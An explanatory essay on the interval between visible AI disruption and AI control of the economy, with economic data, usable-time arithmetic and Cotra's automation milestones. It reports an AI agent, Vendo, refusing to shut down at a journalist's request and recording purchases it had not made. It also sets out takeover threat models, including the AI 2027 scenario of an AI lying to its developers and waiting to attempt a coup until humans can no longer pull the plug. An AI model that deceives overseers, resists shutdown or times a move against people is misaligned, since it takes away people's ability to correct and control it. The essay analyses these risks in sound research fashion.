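# The window between visible AI disruption and AI control of the productive economy

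## What is the window, and why does it matter?

Advanced AI may disrupt people's lives well before it can run an economy without them. The window is the time between when that disruption becomes visible and when AI gains practical control of production. It could last decades or months, or not exist at all if control came first. Suppose that within a few years software does most of the work that programmers, clerks and call-centre staff do now. The people who lose their jobs march, strike and vote, and politicians start to respond. Meanwhile, engineers still keep the power stations going, miners still dig the ore, and technicians still tend the machines that make the chips the software runs on. As long as AI depends on these workers, people who want to slow or redirect it have leverage over it, because it would stop if enough of the workers stopped working.

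At present, production depends completely on people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and weeders, but by 100% without people, because the machines "would just sit there". She thinks the same is true of every major sector. Chip-making may be the hardest case. Cotra discusses it with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know things that are hard to write down, such as the settings that keep one particular machine from going wrong.

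### The terms

Visible disruption means harm or upheaval that the public and politicians notice and blame on AI, such as mass job loss or a serious incident. If AI cut hiring and everyone blamed interest rates, the disruption would not be visible in this sense.

AI systems have practical control of production when they direct most of it and people can no longer stop or redirect them without intolerable losses. This definition does not depend on legal ownership or economic growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy" in which measured activity grows explosively while humans lose control of it. Shareholders in such an economy could still legally own everything.

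AI does not have to do every job itself to have control. Cotra defines a stricter milestone, self-sufficient AI, as AI systems and infrastructure that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human died. But Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI could rule the world securely while still needing people for some physical tasks. Lee imagines a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. He thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace those people, and he hopes they would refuse. If they could refuse and survive the consequences, AI would not yet have practical control, even if it gave all the orders.

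They would have leverage, the ability to change what other people do by withholding something those people need or imposing a loss on them. Miners have leverage because they can strike, voters because they can unseat a member of parliament, and governments because they can refuse an export licence.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the end result as a condition in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

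The point of no return is the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. The term comes from *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, where the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this can happen years before any AI holds political power. He adds that people's influence may fade over several years instead of ending on one day, and may already have begun to fade.

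### Counting the usable time

Arguments about the window tend to run several quantities together, and four letters help to keep them apart. The notation is home-made: none of the writers discussed here uses it. D is the date when disruption becomes visible, C the date when AI gains practical control of production, and P the point of no return. R is a length of time, the time that institutions need to get from first alarm to measures that work. Then

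usable time = (the earlier of C and P) − D − R

The formula takes the earlier of C and P because either one ends the chance to act. It subtracts R because a parliament that recognizes the problem on day D still has to debate, pass laws, hire inspectors and perhaps negotiate with other countries.

If D is 2028, C is 2036, P is 2031 and R is two years, the window is eight years long. But the point of no return comes three years after D, and responding takes two of those years, which leaves one usable year. Ignoring P would give six. Moving C to 2046 while P stays at 2031 would lengthen the window by ten years without adding any usable time, so in a case like this, a forecaster who wants to know whether people can still change course should focus on P and R rather than C.

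The usable time can easily be negative, as it is with approximate dates from *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The scenario has two endings. In the one where the company keeps racing, 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington in late 2026, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future, and a robot economy grows over 2028 and 2029. If the protest marks D, the end of 2027 marks P and 2029 marks C, the window is about three years long, but only one of those years falls before P. With R at two years, the usable time is about minus one year. This choice of D is generous, because a protest of 10,000 people is weak evidence that the country has noticed. The scenario's "huge outcry" comes later, in 2027, when the public learns that OpenBrain's AI has lied to the company's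 researchers, and counting from then makes the usable time even more negative.

P can also fall before D, in which case the usable time is negative whatever R may be. Kokotajlo takes that possibility seriously.

Two years for R is a guess, and for large reforms an optimistic one. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay of May 2026, points out that the political adjustment to the Industrial Revolution took most of a century. It ran through Chartism (the British mass movement for the vote), socialist parties, trade unions and several revolutions before anything stable came out. The essay also holds that American economic policy reacts to shocks and does not prepare for them. On the other hand, a government can order a data centre to shut down much faster than it can rebuild a welfare state, so R depends on the measure. Preparation shortens it. The essay asks AI companies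 to build displacement indicators and "self-activating triggers" now, and a trigger that Congress had already passed into law would bring R close to zero for that one measure. (The essay has a "potentially narrow window" of its own, but it means the time for planning before a backlash starts. That period closes at about the point where the window discussed here opens.)

P also depends on the measure. A general strike and a cut in chip supplies may stop being effective on different dates. Some versions of P may also be reversible. *AI timelines and points of no return*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers a "soft" point of no return, when people could still switch the AI off in theory but the geopolitical will to do it has gone. One participant objects that geopolitical will comes and goes, so its absence in one year proves little about the next. This seems right, and it exposes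 a weakness of the formula, which treats D and P as independent. Visible disruption could bring the will back and so push P later. The formula is useful for checking whether an argument has left something out, but not for forecasting.

### What hangs on it

People worried about AI takeover were the first to care about this interval, because an AI system that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would also destroy itself. On this view, AI's dependence on people gives them some protection. Cotra therefore treats AI self-sufficiency as a precondition for AI causing human extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* applies the same reasoning to a timeline in which most of the economy is automated by about 2029 and misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could move against humanity as early as 2030.

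AI's dependence on human labour gives people only limited protection. It does not rule out loss of control, since AI might coerce or persuade people into doing the physical work. It would not deter an AI system that is indifferent to its own survival, and Kokotajlo has suggested that some systems might even want a catastrophe. It also does little for people who don't realise they need protection. In the racing version of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's most advanced system could plausibly attempt a coup at the end of 2027. It holds back because humans could still likely "pull the plug", and makes itself useful to senators and generals instead. Human labour remains necessary for another year or two, but nobody takes advantage of this.

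People who worry about gradual disempowerment think humans could lose control to AI without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests fairly well because they needed people. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending, paid for mostly from wages, makes up around 70% of GDP. That dependence gives strikes, boycotts and votes much of their power. If AI takes over the work, firms will have less reason to bargain with workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens.

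As automation makes the disruption more visible, it also reduces people's leverage, because those who lose their jobs can no longer put pressure on the economy by striking. A year near the start of the window, just after D, is therefore probably worth several near the end, just before C. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder course, relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich through shares or a basic income while their influence shrinks. In that case there might be little anger to notice, and D could arrive very late or never.

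The Free Systems essay describes "jobless prosperity", in which output rises while employment falls. It contrasts this with the Depression, when the financial elite had lost heavily alongside farmers and the unemployed, which helped make the New Deal possible. In a boom, the winners would still have their money, and presumably every reason to spend it defending the boom. Voters would be angry at being shut out, and the essay suggests they might prevent the boom altogether. Whether they could would depend on how much time and leverage they still had when unease turned into backlash, meaning organised demands to restrict AI or punish its developers.

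In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose that opponents of advanced AI use anger at rapid job losses to win a lasting international ban on the research. This strategy, which they call automation leveraging, only works if the job losses come while a ban would still help. They acknowledge that AI may become dangerous long before companies use it widely enough to provoke a labour revolt, which in the notation above would put P before D. They reply that building highly capable models takes enormous investment and that investors want profitable products along the way, so rapid automation might arrive before the models that threaten survival. This reply has some force, but it addresses only the order of D and P and leaves out R. A labour movement would have to organise across borders, win elections and secure a treaty, so D would need to come years before P, and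 investors' demand for profitable products does not guarantee a gap that long.

### Late AI and short windows

The window is the time between visible AI disruption and AI control of the productive economy, and it can be short in any decade. An AI timeline is a forecast of when some capability will arrive, so someone who expects advanced AI in 2050 can still have reason to worry about the window. In the table below, only the second row comes from a published scenario.

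| Case | D | C | P | R (years) | Window, C − D (years) | Usable time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worked example | 2028 | 2036 | 2031 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| *AI 2027*, racing ending | late 2026 | 2029 | end of 2027 | 2 | about 3 | about −1 |
| Early disruption, slow robots | 2027 | 2040 | 2038 | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| Late disruption, fast rollout | 2050 | 2052 | 2051 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

People in the last row have more than twenty extra years to prepare before anything happens. But if they wait for visible disruption before acting, they are worse off than people in the third row, where disruption starts in 2027.

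Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* draws a related distinction between when the point of no return comes and what the "crucial period" before it is like, including whether there are small failures to learn from, whether most people are alarmed, and whether many projects or only a few hold the leading systems. He also warns against using economic growth to judge how close the point of no return is. In one of his scenarios, a government requisitions the country's big computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is far too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return passes quickly while growth picks up only gradually.

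A later date might shorten the window. Cotra expects that if the abilities needed for self-sufficiency take several more years to develop, earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the chip and power industries by then. Companies could then put the newest systems into factories already built for them, whereas today they would have to start almost from scratch. But the earlier automation would also eliminate jobs, and people might notice, which would bring D forward and lengthen the window again. The net effect depends on which industries lose jobs first. Replacing a few thousand technicians in chip plants would attract less attention than using the same technology to replace office workers on a large scale, and it would do more to bring C closer.

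## When does AI disruption become visible, and has it?

The window opens when the public and politicians notice harm and blame AI for it. Four kinds of event could mark its opening: mass job losses, falling incomes or share prices, a serious incident caused by an AI system, and demands from organised groups for restrictions on AI. In 2026 the United States had a crash in software shares, several AI incidents and an election in which voters turned against data centres, but unemployment fell.

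Signs of AI disruption appear at different times because different groups produce them. Investors trade on what they expect, so share prices can fall years before anyone loses a job. Axios' *We've been warned* reports that software companies lost $2 trillion of market value in ten weeks early in 2026, as investors worked out which tasks the newest models would take over. Employers move more slowly, and they can stop hiring without laying anyone off. A single AI system can cause a damaging incident without any change in the economy. Political demands can form around whatever affects people first, which may be AI-related construction near their town.

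A fall in software shares is a poor marker for the start of the window, because most people who don't own the shares will hardly notice, and prices recover if investors turn out to be wrong. The other signs deserve more attention, and Free Systems gives the most developed account of how they connect.

### Anxiety and backlash

Free Systems argued in May 2026 that Americans were anxious about AI but no backlash had begun, because bad feeling had not yet turned into "concrete demands for tangible, punitive policies".

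One is that few voters cared much about AI. It did not make the list of Americans' 20 most important issues, and when a Fox News poll in April asked people to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% could have said AI. A January survey by the pollster David Shor had found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue, but from a very low base. Politicians weren't asking for much either. Free Systems collected the AI bills that state legislatures had considered over three years and found that most dealt with near-term matters such as child safety and schools. The bills about work mostly limited how employers could use AI to monitor, hire or fire people, and none dealt with mass displacement. Finally, Democrats and Republicans agreed on regulation only when the questions were vague. When pollsters asked about specific economic measures, Democrats wanted much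 more intervention.

The essay then predicts that real backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and there is a clear public story that AI is to blame. Free Systems calls the two-point threshold "obviously arbitrary", but there is some reasoning behind it. Recent estimates suggest that a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the incumbent party's share of the vote in a presidential election by about one point. Losing two points of the vote would have turned Donald Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat, so a two-point rise in unemployment should frighten any party in power.

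Two points of unemployment is about one worker in fifty, but the political effect may extend beyond the people who lose their jobs. Free Systems cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that downturns shift far more votes than the number of people directly hurt could explain. Later work by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg suggests that this happens because voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing. For example, a plumber with plenty of work may change his vote because his daughter can't find a first job.

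An obvious weakness of the estimate, acknowledged in the essay, is that it comes from elections in which unemployment and growth moved in opposite directions, as they normally do. Nobody knows how voters would react to rising unemployment in a boom. The threshold also depends on the starting date. It is 6.5% if counted from November 2025, when unemployment was 4.5%, and 6% if counted from November 2026.

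### The unemployment rate

By November 2026 the unemployment rate had fallen to 4.0%, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, and in October there were 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person. El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reported that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. So far, this boom has not been jobless in the Free Systems sense.

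The 4.0% unemployment rate makes the labour market look stronger than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and the rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. The labour force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). If AI were driving people out of the labour market altogether, they would be missing from the unemployment rate in the same way.

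But even if all of those 1.04 million people had stayed in the labour force and failed to find work, the unemployment rate would be 4.6% (about 7.9 million out of 171.5 million), still well below 6%. Economists also have more ordinary explanations for the smaller workforce, mainly retirement and tighter immigration. And the number of people outside the labour force who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, which would be surprising if the unemployment rate were missing a large number of discouraged workers.

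AI may even be holding unemployment down for now. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) credits the AI investment boom with lifting blue-collar hiring. Factories added 13,000 jobs in November and construction firms added 8,000. If so, building AI infrastructure is masking some of the job losses from using AI, and those losses could become visible rather suddenly when construction slows.

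There is no clear sign of an AI-driven fall in incomes either. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year to November, the smallest gain in almost six years, while inflation was above the Federal Reserve's 2% target and rising. Many households probably felt poorer. But in CBS News (2026) exit polls for the November midterm elections, voters complained about inflation and Trump's tariffs, which they would not naturally connect with AI.

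### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals can hide disruption in a small group, and people in their early twenties are especially important to watch. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, then compares employment across the groups at each age.

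Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. A year earlier, this shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

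About half of the 19% gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. The gap as a whole comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with dismissals playing a smaller part. Reduced hiring is harder to link to AI than dismissals are, because an applicant who gets no reply may never find out whether the firm bought an AI system, cut its budget or preferred another candidate. Across all ages, employment at the ADP firms grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide displacement.

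They also decline to say that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the ADP records show a larger gap than national surveys do. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use AI to assist their work. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

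Remote work might explain why firms are hiring fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced people instead.

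Lambert and Schindler test this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analyse exposure to AI and to remote work separately, a large increase in either (two standard deviations) predicts that the junior share of new hires will be about five percentage points lower by 2025. The remote-work effect remains when they include both in the same calculation, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

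Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, report that their gap persists when they control for remote work. The two teams also measure slightly different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in jobs up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler look at who was hired, and whom firms advertised for, up to 2025. An AI effect that only became strong in the past year or so would show up in the job counts but barely in the hiring data. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out large effects of AI on work.

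The Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is a more likely cause of the fall in junior hiring than AI, because the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out, as he told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). But he has also argued, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, that the pandemic broke junior jobs up into routine tasks that machines could read. If so, remote work and AI are successive stages of one change, and a regression that treats them as competing causes won't show how much damage AI will do.

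Unemployment among graduates is weaker evidence for the AI explanation. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that put it at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, a high rate for people with degrees. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that a study by Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows unemployment rising over three years among young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the increase.

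These findings are compatible with a 19% employment gap. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop still counts as employed. The New York Fed classifies 42% of recent graduates as underemployed, meaning roughly that they work in jobs that don't require a degree.

Adoption figures are also evidence against an early AI effect. Employ America notes that only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, the first month of the Census Bureau's series on AI use, and graduates had been losing ground for years by then. AI could hardly have caused a decline that began before many firms used it. This argument gets weaker as adoption spreads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use AI, but workers can use AI even if their firms haven't adopted it, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

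Employers seem to expect the effect to grow. In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners but also of experienced staff. In an experiment within the survey, they were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new junior employee when the work needed judgement. Firms may not act on these intentions.

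The economist Jed Kolko told Good Morning America that the research was "collectively inconclusive". That still seems fair. Young people are finding it harder to get into office jobs, and AI may well account for a growing part of the difficulty, but nobody can yet say how much.

### How high could unemployment go?

Free Systems reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that within five years half of entry-level office jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10–20%. It also reports that economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. The table below compares these forecasts with the November 2026 rate and applies the rule that each percentage point of unemployment corresponds to one percentage point of the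 vote.

| Unemployment rate | Rise from 4.0% (points) | Incumbent party's loss (points of vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' overall forecast: about 5% | 1 | about 1 |
| Economists' forecast with rapid AI progress: 6% | 2 | about 2 |
| Amodei's forecast: 10–20% | 6–16 | too far outside past experience to estimate |

Unemployment in the economists' rapid scenario exactly matches the Free Systems threshold. So even forecasters who expect nothing like a jobs collapse can imagine enough unemployment to set off a backlash by 2030, provided people blame AI for it.

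The unemployment rate may be the wrong measure to watch, though, because it could miss most of a fall in employment. In the rapid scenario, the economists' forecasts for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 ranged from roughly 45% to 65%, compared with 61.8% in November 2026. If that share were 55%, the middle of the range, and unemployment were 6%, the unemployment rate would have risen by only two points, but the share of adults with a job would have fallen from about 59% to under 52%.

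*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) traces the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to two questions: how quickly firms will be able to rely on AI for most office tasks, and how many new jobs will appear as they do. Amodei expects fast adoption and has said he would bet against new jobs making up for the losses. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute mostly agreed that AI would improve but differed over what very capable AI would do to the economy, so another impressive model may not change many of their minds.

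### The polls and the midterms

By autumn 2026, Americans had become fairly gloomy about AI. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% called AI bad for society and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Half still said it was good for them personally. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October index, based on more than 7,300 adults, that scored feeling about AI at 42 out of 100. Respondents expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Free Systems would call all of this anxiety, because it concerns what people think will happen and contains no demands.

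The demands came in November and concerned data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved limits on building them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a construction ban in Ohio. Most voters had no such measure on their ballot, but PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In exit polls, a majority of voters said data centres were a top issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). That result isn't strictly comparable with the 1% in the Fox News poll, because exit polls normally give voters a list of issues, and people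 will agree that an issue matters even if they would never have raised it themselves.

A construction ban is a concrete demand. In May, Free Systems had listed data-centre moratoria among the bad ideas that politicians would turn to if a wave of job losses caught them unprepared. Six months later, voters adopted some moratoria without any such wave, so the essay's forecast of the order of events was at least partly wrong.

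It is less clear that voters were reacting to AI. When the same survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres in August, 65% opposed having one built in their community. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% said they generally distrusted AI or its makers, and the researchers do not list job losses among the main reasons. Free Systems, following the journalist Matthew Yglesias, had already suggested that much of this opposition was the kind that any large building project attracts. A company might be able to overcome that kind of opposition by paying for its own power and water, but this would be less likely to satisfy people who think AI will take their children's jobs.

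AI job losses don't explain the Republican defeat either. Unemployment had fallen over the previous year, so the one-for-one rule would have predicted a small gain for the party in power. That rule describes presidential elections, though, and the president's party usually loses ground at midterms. Majorities of young voters, Latinos and women told CBS News that the cost of living was crucial to their vote.

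### Who gets the blame

Whether the window has opened depends on which signs count. AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests in 2026. People have also made organised demands, although most of them seem to be worried about water, noise and bills. Labour market data show a warning sign in one age group but none in the national rate. One could reasonably date the start of the window to the second half of 2026 if public alarm and some political action are enough, but it hasn't opened if the standard is mass job losses that people blame on AI.

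Whether voters correctly identify the cause of job losses matters as much as the number of jobs lost. They could blame immigrants or the president for jobs that AI destroyed, in which case nobody would press for limits on AI before the window closed. They could also blame AI for a slump it had little to do with. The window would then open early, which might help people who want AI restricted, but a movement based on that mistake could collapse once hiring recovered.

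The next test may come in the first half of 2027, when Samuel Tombs of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics expects American job growth to slow to 50,000 a month. He told the Los Angeles Times that the causes would be higher interest rates and companies using AI for work that people used to do. If he is right, economists will have to separate the two causes almost as the slowdown happens, though they still disagree about what happened to junior hiring in 2022. Before they reach an answer, the president's opponents will blame his economic policy, and AI companies will have good reason to blame the Federal Reserve.

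This uncertainty also limits what anyone can prepare in advance, including the self-activating triggers that Free Systems proposes. The essay concedes that the United States cannot yet attribute unemployment to AI precisely. A law that paid compensation once AI had eliminated two million jobs would need an official way to count them. Without one, payments would start only after a political fight over the number, the delay that automatic triggers are supposed to avoid.

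## What would count as AI controlling production?

The window closes when AI has practical control of production, but its end could be defined differently. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by changing the definition.

The table ranks four candidates by how much AI would still need people.

| Endpoint | What AI does | What it still needs from people |
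|---|---|---|
| AI makes most business decisions | Hires, buys, sets prices, plans output | Skilled and manual work, and owners who tolerate it |
| Firms and states cannot switch it off at a bearable cost | The same, with no workable substitute | Skilled and manual work |
| AI directs the people who do the manual work | Also supplies the know-how | Hands |
| AI is self-sufficient | Everything | Nothing |

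These endpoints could arrive in a different order from the one in the table. The switch-off endpoint depends on what people would lose without AI, while the other three depend on what AI can do and what it would lose without people. A country could be unable to distribute food without AI while the AI still relied on millions of lorry drivers. A self-sufficient AI system could meet the strongest test in the table without controlling anything, if it shut down whenever its owners told it to.

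### Owning, managing and stopping

A small shop in San Francisco shows that owning a business, managing it and having the power to stop it can be separate. The start-up Andon Labs opened Andon Market to see whether an AI agent called Luna could run a business. Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Moneywise reports that Luna received a $100,000 budget, access to a credit card and an instruction to turn a profit.

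Luna does most of the managing at Andon Market, but Andon Labs owns the business and can presumably close it whenever it likes. The website's "AI-owned" label and Luna's signature as "Owner" are marketing. Andon Labs had to sign the lease, and its staff still approve significant purchases. It is also the legal employer of the two full-time workers Luna hired (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

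Another of the company's agents, Vendo, took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference. One of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the journalist was in effect a customer, and a shopkeeper that shut down whenever a customer asked would not be much use. The refusal would matter more if Andon Labs had given the order and then found that it couldn't cut Vendo off by other means, but Lichtenberg reports neither. Vendo also managed the orders rather poorly under pressure. It lost track of several, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then bought everything in a rush the night before the conference.

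Closing one shop costs its owner little, but the owner of a larger business may be able to switch off its AI and yet be unable to afford to. A supermarket chain that switched off its AI would lose customers to rivals that kept theirs. If a government made every chain switch off together, none would lose ground to the others, so a whole industry might withstand a step that would ruin one firm. Acting together can also make a shutdown harder to bear, since a city can easily cope with one closed supermarket but not with all of them closed at once. Whether AI controls production therefore depends on what people could stop if they acted together, through governments where necessary.

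### Self-sufficient AI

The far end of the table describes AI that doesn't need humans. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets out what such systems would have to manage on their own.

Just to survive, AI systems would need to keep the power on, because their chips stop without it. Power stations and data centres wear out, so the systems would also have to operate large numbers of robots to inspect, repair and eventually replace these facilities.

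The AI systems might first multiply through software changes, for example by compressing themselves into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, the AI systems would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), and build new data centres and power stations. The robots would also need replacing, so the production system would have to include robot factories and their suppliers.

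Sustained growth would be even harder, because the AI systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would take science and technology well beyond what people have now.

Today's robots are a long way from this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that most humanoid robots can't do much useful work, and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Cotra and Lee differ by decades in their forecasts of how quickly that could change.

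Cotra's definition requires more than capability. Coinlive reports that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had earlier suggested defining artificial general intelligence as AI that could continue civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared and it had been uploaded into a robot body. His test assumes the robot body, whereas Cotra's requires that the robots and factories already be in place or that AI be able to build them before the power fails. If electricity companies kept human crews in their plants even though robots could do the work, AI might be capable of self-sufficiency without having achieved it. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can, so she doesn't think this gap would last long. But a government could delay self-sufficiency by keeping people in essential jobs, without making the AI any less capable.

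It is also hard to say where the AI industry ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that chips depend on ores, logistics and thousands of component makers, many of which have much less reason to automate than a chip factory does. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would do most of these jobs, so nobody would have to automate each one separately. If she is wrong, a few obscure suppliers could keep AI dependent on people long after chip factories have stopped using human workers.

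### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no test, and a sector can change enormously before passing it. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the change into three stages. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce something, however little, without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would do more damage than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

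AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A person working with a chess program can still draw against a program playing alone, but only by accepting every move their own program suggests, so the person adds cost without improving the play.

A little algebra makes the stages easier to compare. Let Y be a sector's output when people and AI work together, A the output of AI and its machines alone, and H the output of people without AI but with their ordinary tools. (The letters are not Cotra's.) Then

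loss from removing people = 1 − A/Y

loss from removing AI = 1 − H/Y

Adequacy begins when A rises above zero, parity when A passes H, and supremacy when A passes Y. The table shows a hypothetical glass industry at each stage, with output in tonnes per day.

| Stage | Y | A | H | Loss without people | Loss without AI | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 100% | 30% | 130% |
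| Just past adequacy | 1,400 | 70 | 700 | 95% | 50% | 145% |
| Just past parity | 2,000 | 800 | 700 | 60% | 65% | 125% |
| Well past parity | 2,800 | 2,240 | 700 | 20% | 75% | 95% |
| Supremacy | 3,500 | 3,675 | 700 | −5% (a gain) | 80% | 75% |

If removing AI would cut output by 30%, removing people wouldn't necessarily cut it by 70%, because much of the glass needs both. If AI controls the furnace and people clear the jams, the same tonne of glass is lost when either is removed. That tonne counts towards both losses, so their sum can exceed 100%. If AI could later do much of what people do, and people could still do some of what AI does, each could do part of the other's work and the sum would fall below 100%. The two losses add up to exactly 100% only when A + H = Y, which means that people and AI neither help nor hinder each other.

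The parity row shows that AI can reach parity without controlling production. AI is now worth more to the industry than its workers are, but glass output would still fall by 60% if all the workers walked out, which gives them a lot of leverage.

H stays at 700 throughout the table, which is probably too optimistic. Glassworkers retire, young people stop learning the trade, and firms scrap equipment that people can operate. If H had fallen to 100 by the parity row, switching off the AI would reduce output by 95% instead of 65%. The industry would also have reached parity much earlier, when A passed 100 tonnes, even though the AI was no better at making glass. So AI can become impossible to give up partly because people lose the skills and equipment to produce without it.

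### The six milestones

Cotra expects AI research and AI production to set the pace for all other sectors. She uses "AI production" to mean chips, chip factories, the firms that equip them, power stations and everything else needed to build and run AI. Each of these two sectors has three stages, for six milestones in total.

| Stage | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI agents make some progress with every human researcher and engineer gone | Machines make and run some AI hardware with every human worker gone |
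| Parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people | Losing the AI would cut output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without people | Output would rise without people |

When she wrote the essay in 2026, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if AI agents replaced every researcher, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she thought tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still push research forward a little over several years. Nobody is likely to know at the time whether research has reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

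Cotra's earlier definition of full automation of AI research is much stricter than adequacy. In her predictions for 2026, also published in Planned Obsolescence, AI research would count as fully automated if the leading AI company dismissed all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%. She calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and places it somewhat beyond parity. In the glass industry, AI passes the same test in the fourth row, where removing people causes a 20% loss.

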